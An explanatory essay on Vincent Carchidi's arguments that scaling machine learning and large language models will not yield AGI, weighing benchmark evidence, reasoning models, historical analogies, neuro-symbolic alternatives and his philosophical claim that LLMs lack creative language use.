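# Vincent Carchidi's skepticism about AGI claims and scaling

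## Vincent Carchidi and the AGI claims he disputes

Vincent J. Carchidi is a defense and technology analyst who also writes on cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. He disputes the view, common among AI companies and in Washington, that giving today's systems more data and computing power will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. Today's systems use machine learning, in which software picks up patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Carchidi thinks machine learning is useful but limited, and he separately denies that better test scores show a mind that uses language freely, as people do.

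Carchidi holds a master's degree in political science from Villanova University and does independent research in cognitive science. In 2025 the New Lines Institute, a Washington think tank, listed him as a non-resident scholar at the Middle East Institute and a non-resident fellow at the Orion Policy Institute; the Middle East Institute now calls him a guest contributor. His list of *Published Works* includes journal articles on the Go-playing program AlphaGo (2022) and on language models (2024). His policy writing on the limits of machine learning begins with *What if Machine Learning Is Less Than It Seems?* (*The National Interest*, August 2022), which urged the US Defense Department to prepare for an "AI winter", a slump in funding after inflated hopes fail. ChatGPT came out three months later, and in *Are We Due for an AI Winter?* (September 2023) he granted that capabilities had "dramatically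 changed" since the first essay. In *American AI Leadership Should Not Be Defined By Machine Learning* (May 2025), he asked the government to fund neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or logic. His March 2026 report, *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, is about safety-critical uses, where he thinks unreliability will keep the technology's impact small.

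### Scaling and prediction error

The systems at issue are mostly large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, that learns to predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Researchers track the average error, or loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. A model that typically gives the right token a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3.

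Scaling means improving such a model by using more data, more parameters and more computation. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls along a power law as training computation grows, provided that model size and data grow suitably with it:

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $C$ is the computation spent on training and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. The model with a loss of 2.3 would get down to about 2.05, which means it would typically give the right token a 13% chance instead of 10%. Halving the loss would take roughly a million times the computation. (Later versions of the law add a floor, because some of what people write next is unpredictable for any model.)

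Those look like terrible returns, but people who believe in scaling have two serious replies. The first is that the necessary computation did become available. Carchidi himself cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that training computation grew by almost eight orders of magnitude between 2012 and 2023, from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the current boom, to OpenAI's GPT-4. The second is that a small drop in loss can mean a large gain in ability. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, used the example of a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the culprit. To predict the next word well, a model has to have followed the plot. Grammar and common phrases account for the easy part of the loss, so once a model has learned those, further improvement has to come from harder things such as facts, arithmetic and people's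 motives.

Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to compare models, seemed to support this. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from law to physics, GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86% in 2023, though nobody had written separate modules for law or physics. Guessing would score 25%. To people inside the laboratories, the same method seemed to keep working, and each new model seemed to shorten the list of things LLMs could not do. Nando de Freitas, a researcher at DeepMind, had already announced in 2022 that "the game is over". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September 2024 that deep learning had worked and "got predictably better with scale".

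The power law describes only prediction error on text. It has no term for reasoning, and no level of error corresponds to AGI. The case for reaching AGI by scaling therefore depends on what models of each size have been able to do. Microsoft offered the most ambitious interpretation of that record in early 2023.

### GPT-4 and the "Sparks" paper

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in March 2023. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, and the team had months of access to an early, text-only GPT-4 before its release. They ran some standard benchmarks but distrusted them, because GPT-4's training data might have included the questions. Most of the paper therefore consists of tasks that the researchers made up and followed with further questions. The tasks covered mathematics, programming, medicine, law, the use of software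 tools and reasoning about what other people believe.

Two of the requests became well known. The team asked GPT-4 for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and it wrote one. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from typed commands. The request was unusual enough that a ready-made answer was unlikely to exist. The drawing was crude but recognizable. The researchers then removed the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to restore it. GPT-4 put the horn in the right place on the head, which suggested that it could tell which commands drew which part of the animal. They repeated the unicorn request over a month while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings improved.

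Bubeck and colleagues concluded from results like these that GPT-4 "could reasonably be viewed as an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. They judged it by a definition of intelligence that 52 psychologists endorsed in 1994, which covers reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

The paper was more open about GPT-4's limits than its title suggests. GPT-4 made things up, was sensitive to the wording of a question and did badly when an answer needed planning ahead. It gave the wrong number when asked how many primes lie between 150 and 250, but got it right when told to list them before counting. It also could not learn from experience after training, which is one of the abilities in the definition the authors had chosen. They called their method subjective and informal, and wrote that going further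 might require a new paradigm beyond predicting the next word. This last point is close to Carchidi's position, although they rated GPT-4's existing abilities much more highly than he does.

Outsiders could not rerun the paper's tests because OpenAI never released that version of the model, an obvious weakness in the evidence. The paper is also dated, since current models are far ahead of GPT-4 on everything it tested. Critics still cite it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists it in *The AGI Mythology* among its examples of firms asserting that AGI is months or weeks away. That is unfair, because the paper gave no date for AGI.

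### A second way to scale

The trouble with the primes suggested that if a model does better when it writes out its steps, it might do better still if trained in how to write them. Prompting alone had limited benefit. According to an early 2025 essay by Epoch AI, the original GPT-4 gained less and less from being told to think for longer. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely available reasoning model. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to use more computation to work through intermediate steps before it answers.

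OpenAI did not disclose o1's design, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained a similar model, R1. The model tries a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as a sum or a programming exercise, and writes out a chain of steps. If the final answer is right, the training algorithm makes similar chains more probable, without grading the steps themselves. Through this form of reinforcement learning, R1 began to produce longer chains, and its answers improved as the chains grew.

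This gave developers two new ways to use more computation, one during the additional training and one when the model answers. Carchidi describes the change similarly, saying that with o1 OpenAI had only moved scaling to the time when the model produces its output. That was good news for believers in scaling, because this new kind of scaling had barely begun. Epoch AI put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million, while leading laboratories often spend tens of millions on a model's initial training, so there was room for several tenfold increases. Correct chains of steps could also be used to train the next model, which eased the worry about running out of human text.

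The essay therefore gave a roughly 3 in 5 chance that an AI would surpass top human mathematicians at proving theorems by the end of 2027. Given any mathematical statement, the AI would have to find a correct proof or disproof within 30 days more often than any individual mathematician could. The essay expected mathematics to come first because software can easily check proofs, and reinforcement learning needs results that are easy to check. It expected much slower progress on jobs like video editing, where feedback is harder to get, and held that automating all valuable work would take further breakthroughs in autonomy, long-term memory and robotics. Someone can therefore be very optimistic about scaling without expecting it to produce AGI by itself.

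Altman went further. In the September 2024 essay he wrote that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might arrive within "a few thousand days", though it could take longer. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it".

Views like these had reached government by then. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to develop AGI. Carchidi objects that officials had come to treat AI leadership as only a matter of data, chips and energy. In *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for military strategists, he says planners also assume, without examining the more basic question, that engineers can replicate biological intelligence at all.

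### Which AGI?

Altman refers to AGI "as we have traditionally understood it," but people disagree about what AGI means. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Under that definition, it doesn't matter how a system acquired its skills or how much help it had, as long as it works autonomously and outperforms people.

In October 2025, Carchidi wrote on the social network Bluesky that a major shift would be a model that no longer relies on the intelligence of the person prompting it. He cited *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023), which he had already used in his May 2025 report. Voss and Jovanović define AGI as "(semi-)autonomous, adaptive computer systems with the general cognitive capabilities typical for humans". In November, Carchidi wrote on Bluesky that he prefers the original definition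 of AGI. Peter Voss, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg settled on the term in 2002 as the title for a book. They wanted to return to the goals that the founders of AI had in the 1950s, after decades in which the field had built programs for one kind of problem at a time.

For Voss and Jovanović, the important word is "adaptive". They distinguish external intelligence, which belongs to the programmer or data scientist who got the system to do the task, from internal intelligence, where the system itself acquires the knowledge and skill. Their requirements include learning continuously and in real time, forming new concepts without help, and unlearning what turns out to be wrong. A typical LLM acquires nearly all its knowledge before release. Proving a theorem doesn't change its parameters, and it can carry over what it learned only through notes that it can read back. Voss and Jovanović consider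 this close to disqualifying, though it hardly matters under OpenAI's definition if the system keeps proving theorems.

Which evidence is relevant therefore depends on the definition of AGI. A system could do most paid work better than people and still fail the 2002 standard, if engineers had to train each new skill into it. A system could also meet that standard without doing most paid work better than people, since Voss and Jovanović expect early AGI systems to do very poorly on existing benchmarks. Someone who reports a record score and someone who replies that the system is not AGI may both be right if they are using different definitions.

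The older definition also has problems. Voss's list of requirements is not neutral, because he runs a company, Aigo.ai, and the paper presents the approach he favors, cognitive architectures designed around the parts of a human-level mind, as the most direct path to AGI. "Original" is also debatable, because the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997. His definition included being usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, which sounds more like OpenAI's. Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, conceded that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence means.

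Carchidi also stretches the idea he borrows. In the 2023 paper, the external intelligence belongs mainly to the people who build a system. In his May 2025 report, he extends it to the people who use the system, because he says LLMs depend on their "instructions, guides, and clues." That standard is harder to apply, since a new employee also depends on instructions and clues, and nobody concludes that the employer is supplying the intelligence. The relevant measure is how much guidance a system needs compared with a capable person facing the same unfamiliar task, which Carchidi has not quantified.

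## Why he thinks scaling machine learning will not produce AGI

Carchidi made his fullest case against scaling in his May 2025 policy report for the New Lines Institute. Much of the report is history, but its argument depends on the technical claim that machine learning's weaknesses come from the way it works. Carchidi accepts that machine learning is "a critical step" for AI, but he concludes that more data, chips and energy will raise scores without removing those weaknesses.

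### Three waves of AI

He follows DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, in dividing the history of AI into waves. Symbolic AI dominated the First Wave, which faded in the late 1980s. Programmers gave a system facts and rules as explicit symbols, and the system drew conclusions from them. Neural networks that learn from data dominate the Second Wave, which began around 2012. DARPA expects a Third Wave to fix the shortcomings of both, and Carchidi thinks neuro-symbolic AI is the strongest candidate for it.

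Carchidi thinks the strengths and weaknesses of symbolic systems and neural networks have the same source. People can audit a symbolic system step by step, and within its domain it gives the same correct answer every time. But people have to write down all the knowledge it uses, and it fails outside that domain. A neural network learns from data what nobody could write down, which is why one LLM can cover law, chemistry and cooking. But because it learns statistical associations, Carchidi expects it to do worse the less a problem resembles its training data, and nothing in the network certifies that an answer is correct.

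Believers in scaling would dispute part of this. If predicting text well forces a network to learn general methods, as Sutskever's detective novel example was meant to show, then a better network should also handle less familiar problems. That is partly an empirical question. Carchidi cites many experiments, but nearly all of them date from 2022 to 2024 and tested models that companies have since replaced.

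### Four lasting weaknesses

Carchidi finds lasting weaknesses in reasoning and planning, abstraction and generalization, factual accuracy, and analytic depth. The evidence is best for planning, where he relies on Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University. The group tested LLMs on Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which the solver lists the moves needed to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. Software can check every plan, so the scoring doesn't depend on human judgment. GPT-3's performance in 2022 was "dismal". In 2023 GPT-4 solved about 35% of Blocksworld problems, and across several kinds of planning problem only about 12% of its plans worked. Kambhampati attributes these results to something like approximate retrieval, in which an LLM reconstructs material from its training data with enough variation to look like reasoning.

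In a 2024 study of abstraction, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell altered analogy problems on which LLMs had done well, keeping the underlying structure the same. In one kind of problem, the solver reads a story and picks which of two other stories is more analogous to it. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were brittle on most of the variations. In another 2024 study, models that accept images scored close to chance on abstract visual puzzles inspired by child psychology, 40% behind people. Carchidi concludes that when LLMs match people, it is because they met similar enough problems in training. The results don't establish this, because brittleness shows only that an ability transfers unevenly, and a model could still have learned part of a general method.

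His case on factual accuracy is more theoretical. He cites two 2024 papers which argue that hallucinations, the false statements that LLMs produce in fluent prose, are structural, so even perfect and up-to-date data could not ensure complete accuracy. This does not show how often a model will be wrong, since a model that erred once in a million answers would still fall short of complete accuracy, and few users would care. The better evidence is a failed forecast he cites in his March 2026 report for the New Lines Institute. Mustafa Suleyman, then at the start-up Inflection AI, predicted in 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In November 2025 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was still warning people against "blind trust" in the output of these systems.

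Carchidi says that even without hallucinations, LLM answers would lack the analytic depth needed for critical applications. He offers very little evidence for this. He cites an article by Manas Gaur and Amit Sheth, who advocate neuro-symbolic AI in health care, but he gives no measurement of depth, and it is hard to see what result would count against the claim.

Would more data fix any of this? Carchidi thinks it unlikely, mainly because of an April 2024 study of models trained on both images and text. The researchers counted how often each concept appeared in the training data and compared the counts with how well the models handled that concept. Performance rose in a straight line only when the number of examples rose exponentially, roughly as

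$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10} n$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $a$ and $b$ are constants. Going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 buys the same improvement as going from 100 to 1,000. For rare concepts, the data may simply not exist. This is a real problem for anyone who hopes to cover the world by collecting more of it. But believers in scaling already accept steeply diminishing returns, and the study predates reasoning models, which learn partly from their own attempts at problems.

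Neither of the New Lines reports mentions Microsoft's "Sparks" paper, but one can infer how Carchidi's argument would apply to it. The rhyming proof and the unicorn drawing were single successes, and he would want to know how often GPT-4 succeeded on disguised versions of the same requests, which the Microsoft team mostly did not measure.

### What reasoning models changed

In September 2024 the Arizona State group found that o1-preview, the first version of o1, solved 97.8% of the standard Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 had solved 35% a year and a half earlier, a score someone could have taken as evidence of a permanent limit on LLMs. Carchidi calls the new results remarkable, but he thinks the old limits remain.

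His evidence is that the score fell to 52.8% and 37.3% on two altered versions of the test. He mistakenly describes the first as a version with incomplete knowledge. The researchers had kept the logic of the problems intact and replaced the familiar words with misleading ones in the first version and random strings in the second. These changes would not have affected a solver that worked only from the stated rules. In a follow-up, o1-preview's score on the ordinary version dropped to about 24% when the problems needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a much cheaper symbolic planning program, scored 100% every time and guaranteed that its plans were correct.

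Carchidi asks in what sense both systems can "plan". He thinks people now credit AI with an ability on much weaker evidence than computer scientists used to demand. He is right about the guarantee. But Fast Downward only plans, and someone must first state the problem in a formal language. Most people would also make mistakes on a 20-step problem full of nonsense words, and nobody would say they cannot plan.

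A 2024 study by Apple researchers comes closer to supporting his argument. They tested 25 models on variants of grade-school math problems from a benchmark. Some variants changed only names and numbers. Others added a clause that made the problem harder, or one that was irrelevant to the answer, such as the size of some fruit in a problem about counting it. The irrelevant clauses caused what the researchers called "catastrophic" declines in performance. o1-preview held up better than the other models when problems got harder, but irrelevant clauses still hurt its performance significantly. Carchidi takes this as evidence that the models lack genuine logical reasoning. The errors could also come from a habit of using every number given, since nearly every number in a school problem is needed, and children make the same mistake.

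The hardest result for his position came from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with more computation, on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. On the public leaderboard, GPT-4o had scored 9%, and Claude 3.5 and o1-preview had each scored 21%. Carchidi discounts o3's scores because some of the test puzzles might have leaked into its training data, OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public practice puzzles, and the higher score depended on an enormous amount of computation.

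However, he had used scores from the same leaderboard against the earlier models. This is partly defensible, because a leak can only raise a score, so low scores remain informative when high ones are doubtful. But he had no evidence of a leak, and a jump from 21% to 75.7% in about three months is a lot to attribute to one. He did call o3 "directionally significant", but concluded overall that reasoning models improve on some measures without matching gains in reliability, accuracy or depth.

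### Strategic Computing and the AGI Manhattan Project

Carchidi thinks Washington was in a similar position in the early 1980s, when the exciting technology was the expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Japan had started its Fifth Generation computing program, and Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck urged the United States to respond in a book. In 1983 DARPA set up the Strategic Computing program, a ten-year, $1 billion effort according to Ciocca, Horowitz and Kahn's *The Perils of Overhyping Artificial Intelligence* (2021). DARPA wanted a generic expert system that could support many military applications, and it envisioned autonomous, intelligent machines for each of the armed services.

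Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, won over Congress by promising specific applications, which he believed would follow once researchers had developed the underlying technology. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed instead that building applications would produce the technology. The program also funded work across the whole field at once and relied on progress in one area to help the others, so delays in one area held back the rest. This approach rested on a belief that more computing power made general AI a realistic goal. DARPA had reduced its ambitions by 1988, and the program was over by 1993. It had produced advances in computer vision, speech recognition and language understanding, but no general system. Ciocca and colleagues blame its failure for a long AI winter in which funders, including the military, abandoned promising research.

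Carchidi sees the same pattern in the US-China commission's 2024 proposal for an AGI program: a foreign rival, an impressive new technique, and officials who assume that computing power will get them the rest of the way. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest minds at every task. It also wanted Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" for AI, cloud and data-center companies, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that such a project could speed up the scaling of computation by two years, but Carchidi doubts that the extra computation would lead to AGI at all.

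The analogy between expert systems and LLMs is weak because they differ in almost every technical respect. The methods that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics or probability, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* in Communications of the ACM. To give an expert system a new skill, people had to extract the rules from specialists and write them down, so costs grew with every subject. An LLM can learn a new subject from existing text. By Carchidi's own description, expert systems were also dependable but narrow, while LLMs are broad but undependable. The reason expert systems never became general therefore does not apply to LLMs.

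The economics also differ. Carchidi reports that large technology companies planned to spend $320 billion on AI and data centers in 2025, more than 300 times Strategic Computing's total budget, without adjusting for inflation. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by September 2025. Investors could still lose a lot of money, but the current boom doesn't depend on one Pentagon program.

The analogy works better as advice about public spending. A government program that needs a general breakthrough to deliver anything is fragile, whatever the technology. Carchidi wants the National Science Foundation to spend about $20 million over five years on an institute for neuro-symbolic AI that works on particular problems in areas like health care and "decidedly" does not aim for AGI. He also asks for larger budgets for basic research because he thinks the United States needs "new ideas, not just new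 chips".

### The alternative he proposes

Neuro-symbolic systems are meant to combine the breadth of a neural network with the guarantees of a symbolic program. In the Arizona State group's version, an LLM proposes a plan for, say, a Blocksworld problem, and a symbolic program checks each move. If the fourth move lifts a block that has another block on top, the checker rejects the plan and reports the error, and the LLM tries again. The LLM can still propose bad plans, but the checker accepts none of them. The group found that this loop improved the LLMs' performance and that it also works with o1.

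Carchidi's defense example, from Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense* (2025), is a system that RTX BBN Technologies is developing for DARPA. It is meant to extract rules from regulations and explain them to people without legal training. An LLM can write a fluent explanation but may get the rule wrong, so the company is combining language models with logic-based computation to keep the text faithful to the regulation.

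A checker can guarantee an answer only relative to a formal description of the problem, and somebody or something has to translate the messy original, such as the regulations, into that description. If an LLM does the translating, its errors get back into the process. Carchidi quotes critics of Strategic Computing who warned in 1984 that AI systems would "act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". He applies the warning to today's neural networks, but the critics were writing about a program that relied heavily on symbolic systems, the kind he now says can provide guarantees.

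The definition of neuro-symbolic AI is also a problem. Carchidi counts AlphaGo as neuro-symbolic because it combined neural networks with a search algorithm its designers built in. He says o3 may be moving in the same direction, and notes that François Chollet, who created ARC, thinks it is already neuro-symbolic. If a company reaches AGI with an LLM that searches through chains of reasoning and checks them with software, both Carchidi and the advocates of scaling could say they were right. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is awkward for his argument too. It kept the search but learned without any human games, and it beat the original 100 to 0, so some built-in structure helped, but so did replacing human knowledge with more learning.

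Carchidi's more modest argument, that the field should not neglect alternatives to neural networks, is hard to fault. He recalls the complaint that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI who favored rule-based systems, held back neural networks for decades, and he worries that the field is now raising "a generation of Minskys" who favor neural networks instead. The National Science Foundation supported neural-network researchers in the 1980s, when they looked like a long shot. Supporting a few long shots today would cost little compared with what companies spend on LLMs.

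### Safety-critical uses

In his March 2026 report for the New Lines Institute, Carchidi turns from AGI to safety-critical applications of AI, where a failure could harm people or the environment. He takes no position on whether AI systems are intelligent or can reason, and says such words distract from making them safe. Systems for these applications must be accurate and consistent, giving the same output for the same input. He cites a US National Academies report for the claim that statistical learning alone essentially cannot raise reliability from 95% to 99.99999999%.

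Most of the studies he uses here are newer. In February 2025 researchers removed ambiguous questions from older benchmarks so that a perfect score was possible, and found that almost every model still made simple mistakes on almost every benchmark. Three models failed more than 85% of questions that asked which of two events happened second, usually by naming the first. Sometimes a model gave the right order in its written reasoning but the wrong one in its answer. In October 2025 another team changed only the character that separated the examples in a prompt. Replacing an exclamation mark with a question mark lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B, an LLM from Meta, by 40% on one benchmark. A smaller Llama model was less sensitive to such changes, so greater size had not reduced the problem.

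Carchidi adds that operators need to understand a system's output and be able to correct it, and he doubts that the written steps of reasoning models help them do so. In May 2025 the Arizona State group trained three small networks to find paths through a grid, using the recorded steps of a path-finding algorithm. The network that performed best had learned from steps that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, so the steps can improve the answers without explaining them. The experiment used only small networks and grid puzzles, and it does not show how often this happens in commercial reasoning models.

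Carchidi doubts that engineers can solve the problem by accepting some errors and walling the model off from the rest of the system. He argues that an error-prone part threatens everything connected to it, and that a part nobody relies on is hardly worth having. But driverless cars already do a safety-critical job with machine learning at their core. He points to December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and a number of Waymo's cars froze in the street, a real failure of the kind he describes. For passengers, however, the comparison that matters is with human drivers, and Waymo reports in its own safety analyses that its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes than they do. If those analyses are right, a system can be useful and fairly safe without the guarantees he asks for.

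He recommends that the government coordinate $1.5 billion of investment in safety-critical neuro-symbolic research over five years, starting with $200 million in the first year. He stresses that this would add to private work on machine learning and take little or nothing away from it.

### What he has predicted

Carchidi's forecasts are cautious, and few are easy to check. In August 2022 he wrote in The National Interest that it was "not inconceivable" that disappointments "in the coming years" would bring on a new AI winter. He gave no date or probability, and AI spending has so far risen sharply. *The prospect of an AI winter*, a forecast from 2023, is easier to test because it defines a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment and gives it a 5% chance of happening by 2030.

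In September 2023, Carchidi asked whether an AI winter was due. He wrote two articles for The Hill in the spring of 2024, one of them on whether Sam Altman's vision of the future was worth $7 trillion. By that May he was concerned about a lack of new ideas, and he wrote *The Risk to America's AI Dominance is Algorithmic Stagnation* for Geopolitical Monitor. He made his most specific forecast in the 2025 New Lines report, where he predicted that outside testing would probably show that o3, like o1, had limited ability to adapt to new problems and still had the same basic weaknesses. He returned to the theme that July in *The illusion of intelligence*, for ThinkChina.

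In a November 2025 Nextgov article, he considered what would happen if an AI bubble burst, without saying that it would. He wrote that defense contractors might go back to selling AI as "data analytics", and that military agencies in the United States or elsewhere might take over basic research from companies. Contractors would also face more pressure to fix particular shortcomings in the best models.

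In a firmer forecast from March 2026, he says that the productive impact of machine learning "will continue to be" sharply limited because it cannot enter safety-critical work, and that nothing in current LLM research points toward the reliability it would need. He sets no deadline or threshold, but he would be wrong about the economic impact if AI came to do most office work better than people while still failing once in a thousand tasks, even if nobody trusted it to run a nuclear plant.

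## What he says better benchmark scores do and do not show

Carchidi's policy writing is mostly about reliability, but in his work on the philosophy of mind he argues that people use language creatively, in a special sense that goes back to the seventeenth century, and that LLMs do not, however high they score. The latest version of this argument would stand even if LLMs never made a mistake. He made the case to linguists in *Creative Minds Like Ours?* (*Biolinguistics*, 2024) and to general readers in *Rescuing Mind from the Machines* (*Philosophy Now*, 2025). He developed it further in a manuscript, *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, which was still under peer review in June 2026.

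### Descartes, Chomsky and Turing

In 1637 René Descartes proposed two tests for telling a person from a machine built to look like one. One was language. He granted that a machine could utter words, even particular words when something acted on it, but denied that it could arrange them in varied ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. For Descartes, a speaker who passed had a mind, by which he meant a soul. His follower Géraud de Cordemoy added in 1668 that the signs such a speaker makes need not relate to its own state or surroundings, and can give listeners new ideas.

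The linguist Noam Chomsky drew three conditions from these observations, which he together called the creative aspect of language use. First, ordinary speech is stimulus-free, meaning that things around us may prompt a remark but do not determine what it will be. Someone looking at a red chair may say "red" or "chair", or ask what is for dinner. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had argued that stimuli control what people say, but Chomsky objected in 1959 that we can identify the supposed controlling stimulus only after the person has spoken. Second, speech is unbounded, because no list contains everything a person might say. Third, it is appropriate, meaning that other people recognize it as fitting. All three conditions must hold at once. A talking elevator's announcements are appropriate, but they are neither unbounded nor stimulus-free, because they come from a short list and arriving at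 a floor triggers them.

Alan Turing's work on computability in the 1930s made part of this tractable by showing how a finite device could produce endless output. Linguists could then study the system in the brain that generates sentences, but how people use that system remained, in Chomsky's view, a mystery. Carchidi's main distinction follows the same split. He defines productivity as the power to generate new structures from given elements and rules, and creativity as the use of that power in ways that are appropriate but not tied to any fixed stimulus.

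Turing also proposed a language test, in 1950. An interrogator exchanges messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator takes it for the person. Turing meant this to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. Descartes, by contrast, wanted to detect a real property, as litmus paper detects acid. Carchidi is willing to grant that GPT-4 passed Turing's test, but he thinks this proves little, partly because the machine has no choice about taking the test.

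Descartes' own wording supports Carchidi less than he suggests. Descartes thought no machine could arrange words in varied ways to reply sensibly to what people say to it, and LLMs do this. Replying to someone is also a response to input. To argue that LLMs fail the test, Carchidi has to rely on Descartes' remark that people use words to "declare" their thoughts, which Carchidi takes to mean declaring them of their own volition, and on what Cordemoy and Chomsky added.

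### Why higher scores would not change his mind

Carchidi starts from the fact that an LLM produces output only when it receives input. An observer can therefore name the stimulus in advance without knowing the topic or the mood of the person typing, which nobody can do for human conversation. An LLM's answers also fit the questions because developers train the model until its outputs match people's judgments. Carchidi calls this functional appropriateness, meaning that the output fits only in that it serves ends people have set. A model can function or malfunction, but there is no further question of whether it chose its words well.

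On Carchidi's account, a machine that functions better should score higher. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that GPT-2 was far from usable in practice. In 2023 it reported that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. Carchidi accepts that such gains are real and useful. He takes them to show that GPT-4's productive capacity matches lawyers' judgments more closely, while its relation to its surroundings has stayed the same.

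Carchidi predicts different things for LLMs and for people, which weakens his comparison. It is easy to predict that an LLM will answer, but usually impossible to predict what it will answer without running it. Chomsky's complaint against Skinner was about what people say, and people nearly always answer a direct question too. Carchidi could reply that a person is free to stay silent or change the subject. LLMs also decline some requests, but he attributes that to their programming. If the difference between people and LLMs is only the freedom to decline, it is much narrower than the word "creativity" suggests.

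### The unit distance disproof

Carchidi's best example is a mathematical result from 2026. Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A 10-by-10 grid with unit spacing has 100 points and 180 such pairs, and large grids have about $2n$. Erdős found that a cleverly scaled grid does somewhat better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than that. If $u(n)$ is the largest possible number of pairs, the conjecture is

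$$u(n) \le n^{1+o(1)}$$

where $o(1)$ is a quantity that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. To disprove it, someone has to find arrangements for ever larger $n$ with more than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. An OpenAI model did this.

Nobody had written the proof before, so the model had produced a new structure from known elements and rules, which is productivity of a very high order. Carchidi doesn't dispute the proof or play it down. But he says the model's output was appropriate only because it served a goal people had given it, settling the conjecture. He supposes that OpenAI ran the model several times. A run that ended in nonsense would have had the same relation to its prompt as the successful run, and people sorted one from the other. He adds that this would hold even if the model knew its proof was right.

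A graduate student whose adviser assigned the same problem would also have an identifiable prompt and a goal set by someone else. If the student found the same proof, the proof alone would not show whether the student or the AI had been creative in Carchidi's sense. Carchidi would have to point to other facts about the student, such as the student's ability to drop the problem or ask a different one. So his distinction is not about the quality of the mathematics. He more or less accepts this. He admits that his view conflicts with the commonsense idea of creativity, and says he is reviving an older idea rather than trying to defend that one.

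Carchidi's argument also does not imply a limit on what AI can do. He expects LLMs to keep contributing to mathematics and sees no barrier to large social and economic effects. A system could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work, without being creative in his sense.

### How the argument moved

Carchidi sometimes used LLMs' errors as evidence. In the 2025 essay he said that LLMs are only "weakly" unbounded, meaning that they can produce endless strings of words but do not pair those words with meanings. His reasons included that they kept making mistakes and failing to follow instructions, and that they do not learn language through experience in the world, as children do. He also cited a preprint on OpenAI's o3, which the journal *Biolinguistics* published in December 2025.

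For that study, *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave 26 prompts to o3-mini-high, a small relative of the full o3. The model did well on the easy ones, such as counting the r's in "strawberry". The harder ones included a made-up word, "glart", that could be a noun for an alien creature or a verb meaning "to please". With those meanings, "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts" is a sentence that means glarts pleased by other glarts please glarts. When the researchers added another "glarts" at the end, making the sentence ungrammatical, the model accepted it. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which makes no sense on inspection. On a list of 16 sentences, it caught all 11 ungrammatical ones but rejected three of the five grammatical ones. When asked for an ungrammatical sentence,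 it offered "Who did who see?", which is fine as a question. Three further runs of the prompts gave similar results.

Murphy and colleagues concluded that more computation would not readily fix this. Their 26 prompts and small model are limited evidence for that conclusion, and they called the study preliminary and noted that they had no human scores for comparison. Human scores matter here because the Beijing sentence is a well-known illusion that many people accept at first. One of the grammatical sentences that the model rejected was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize of some kind.

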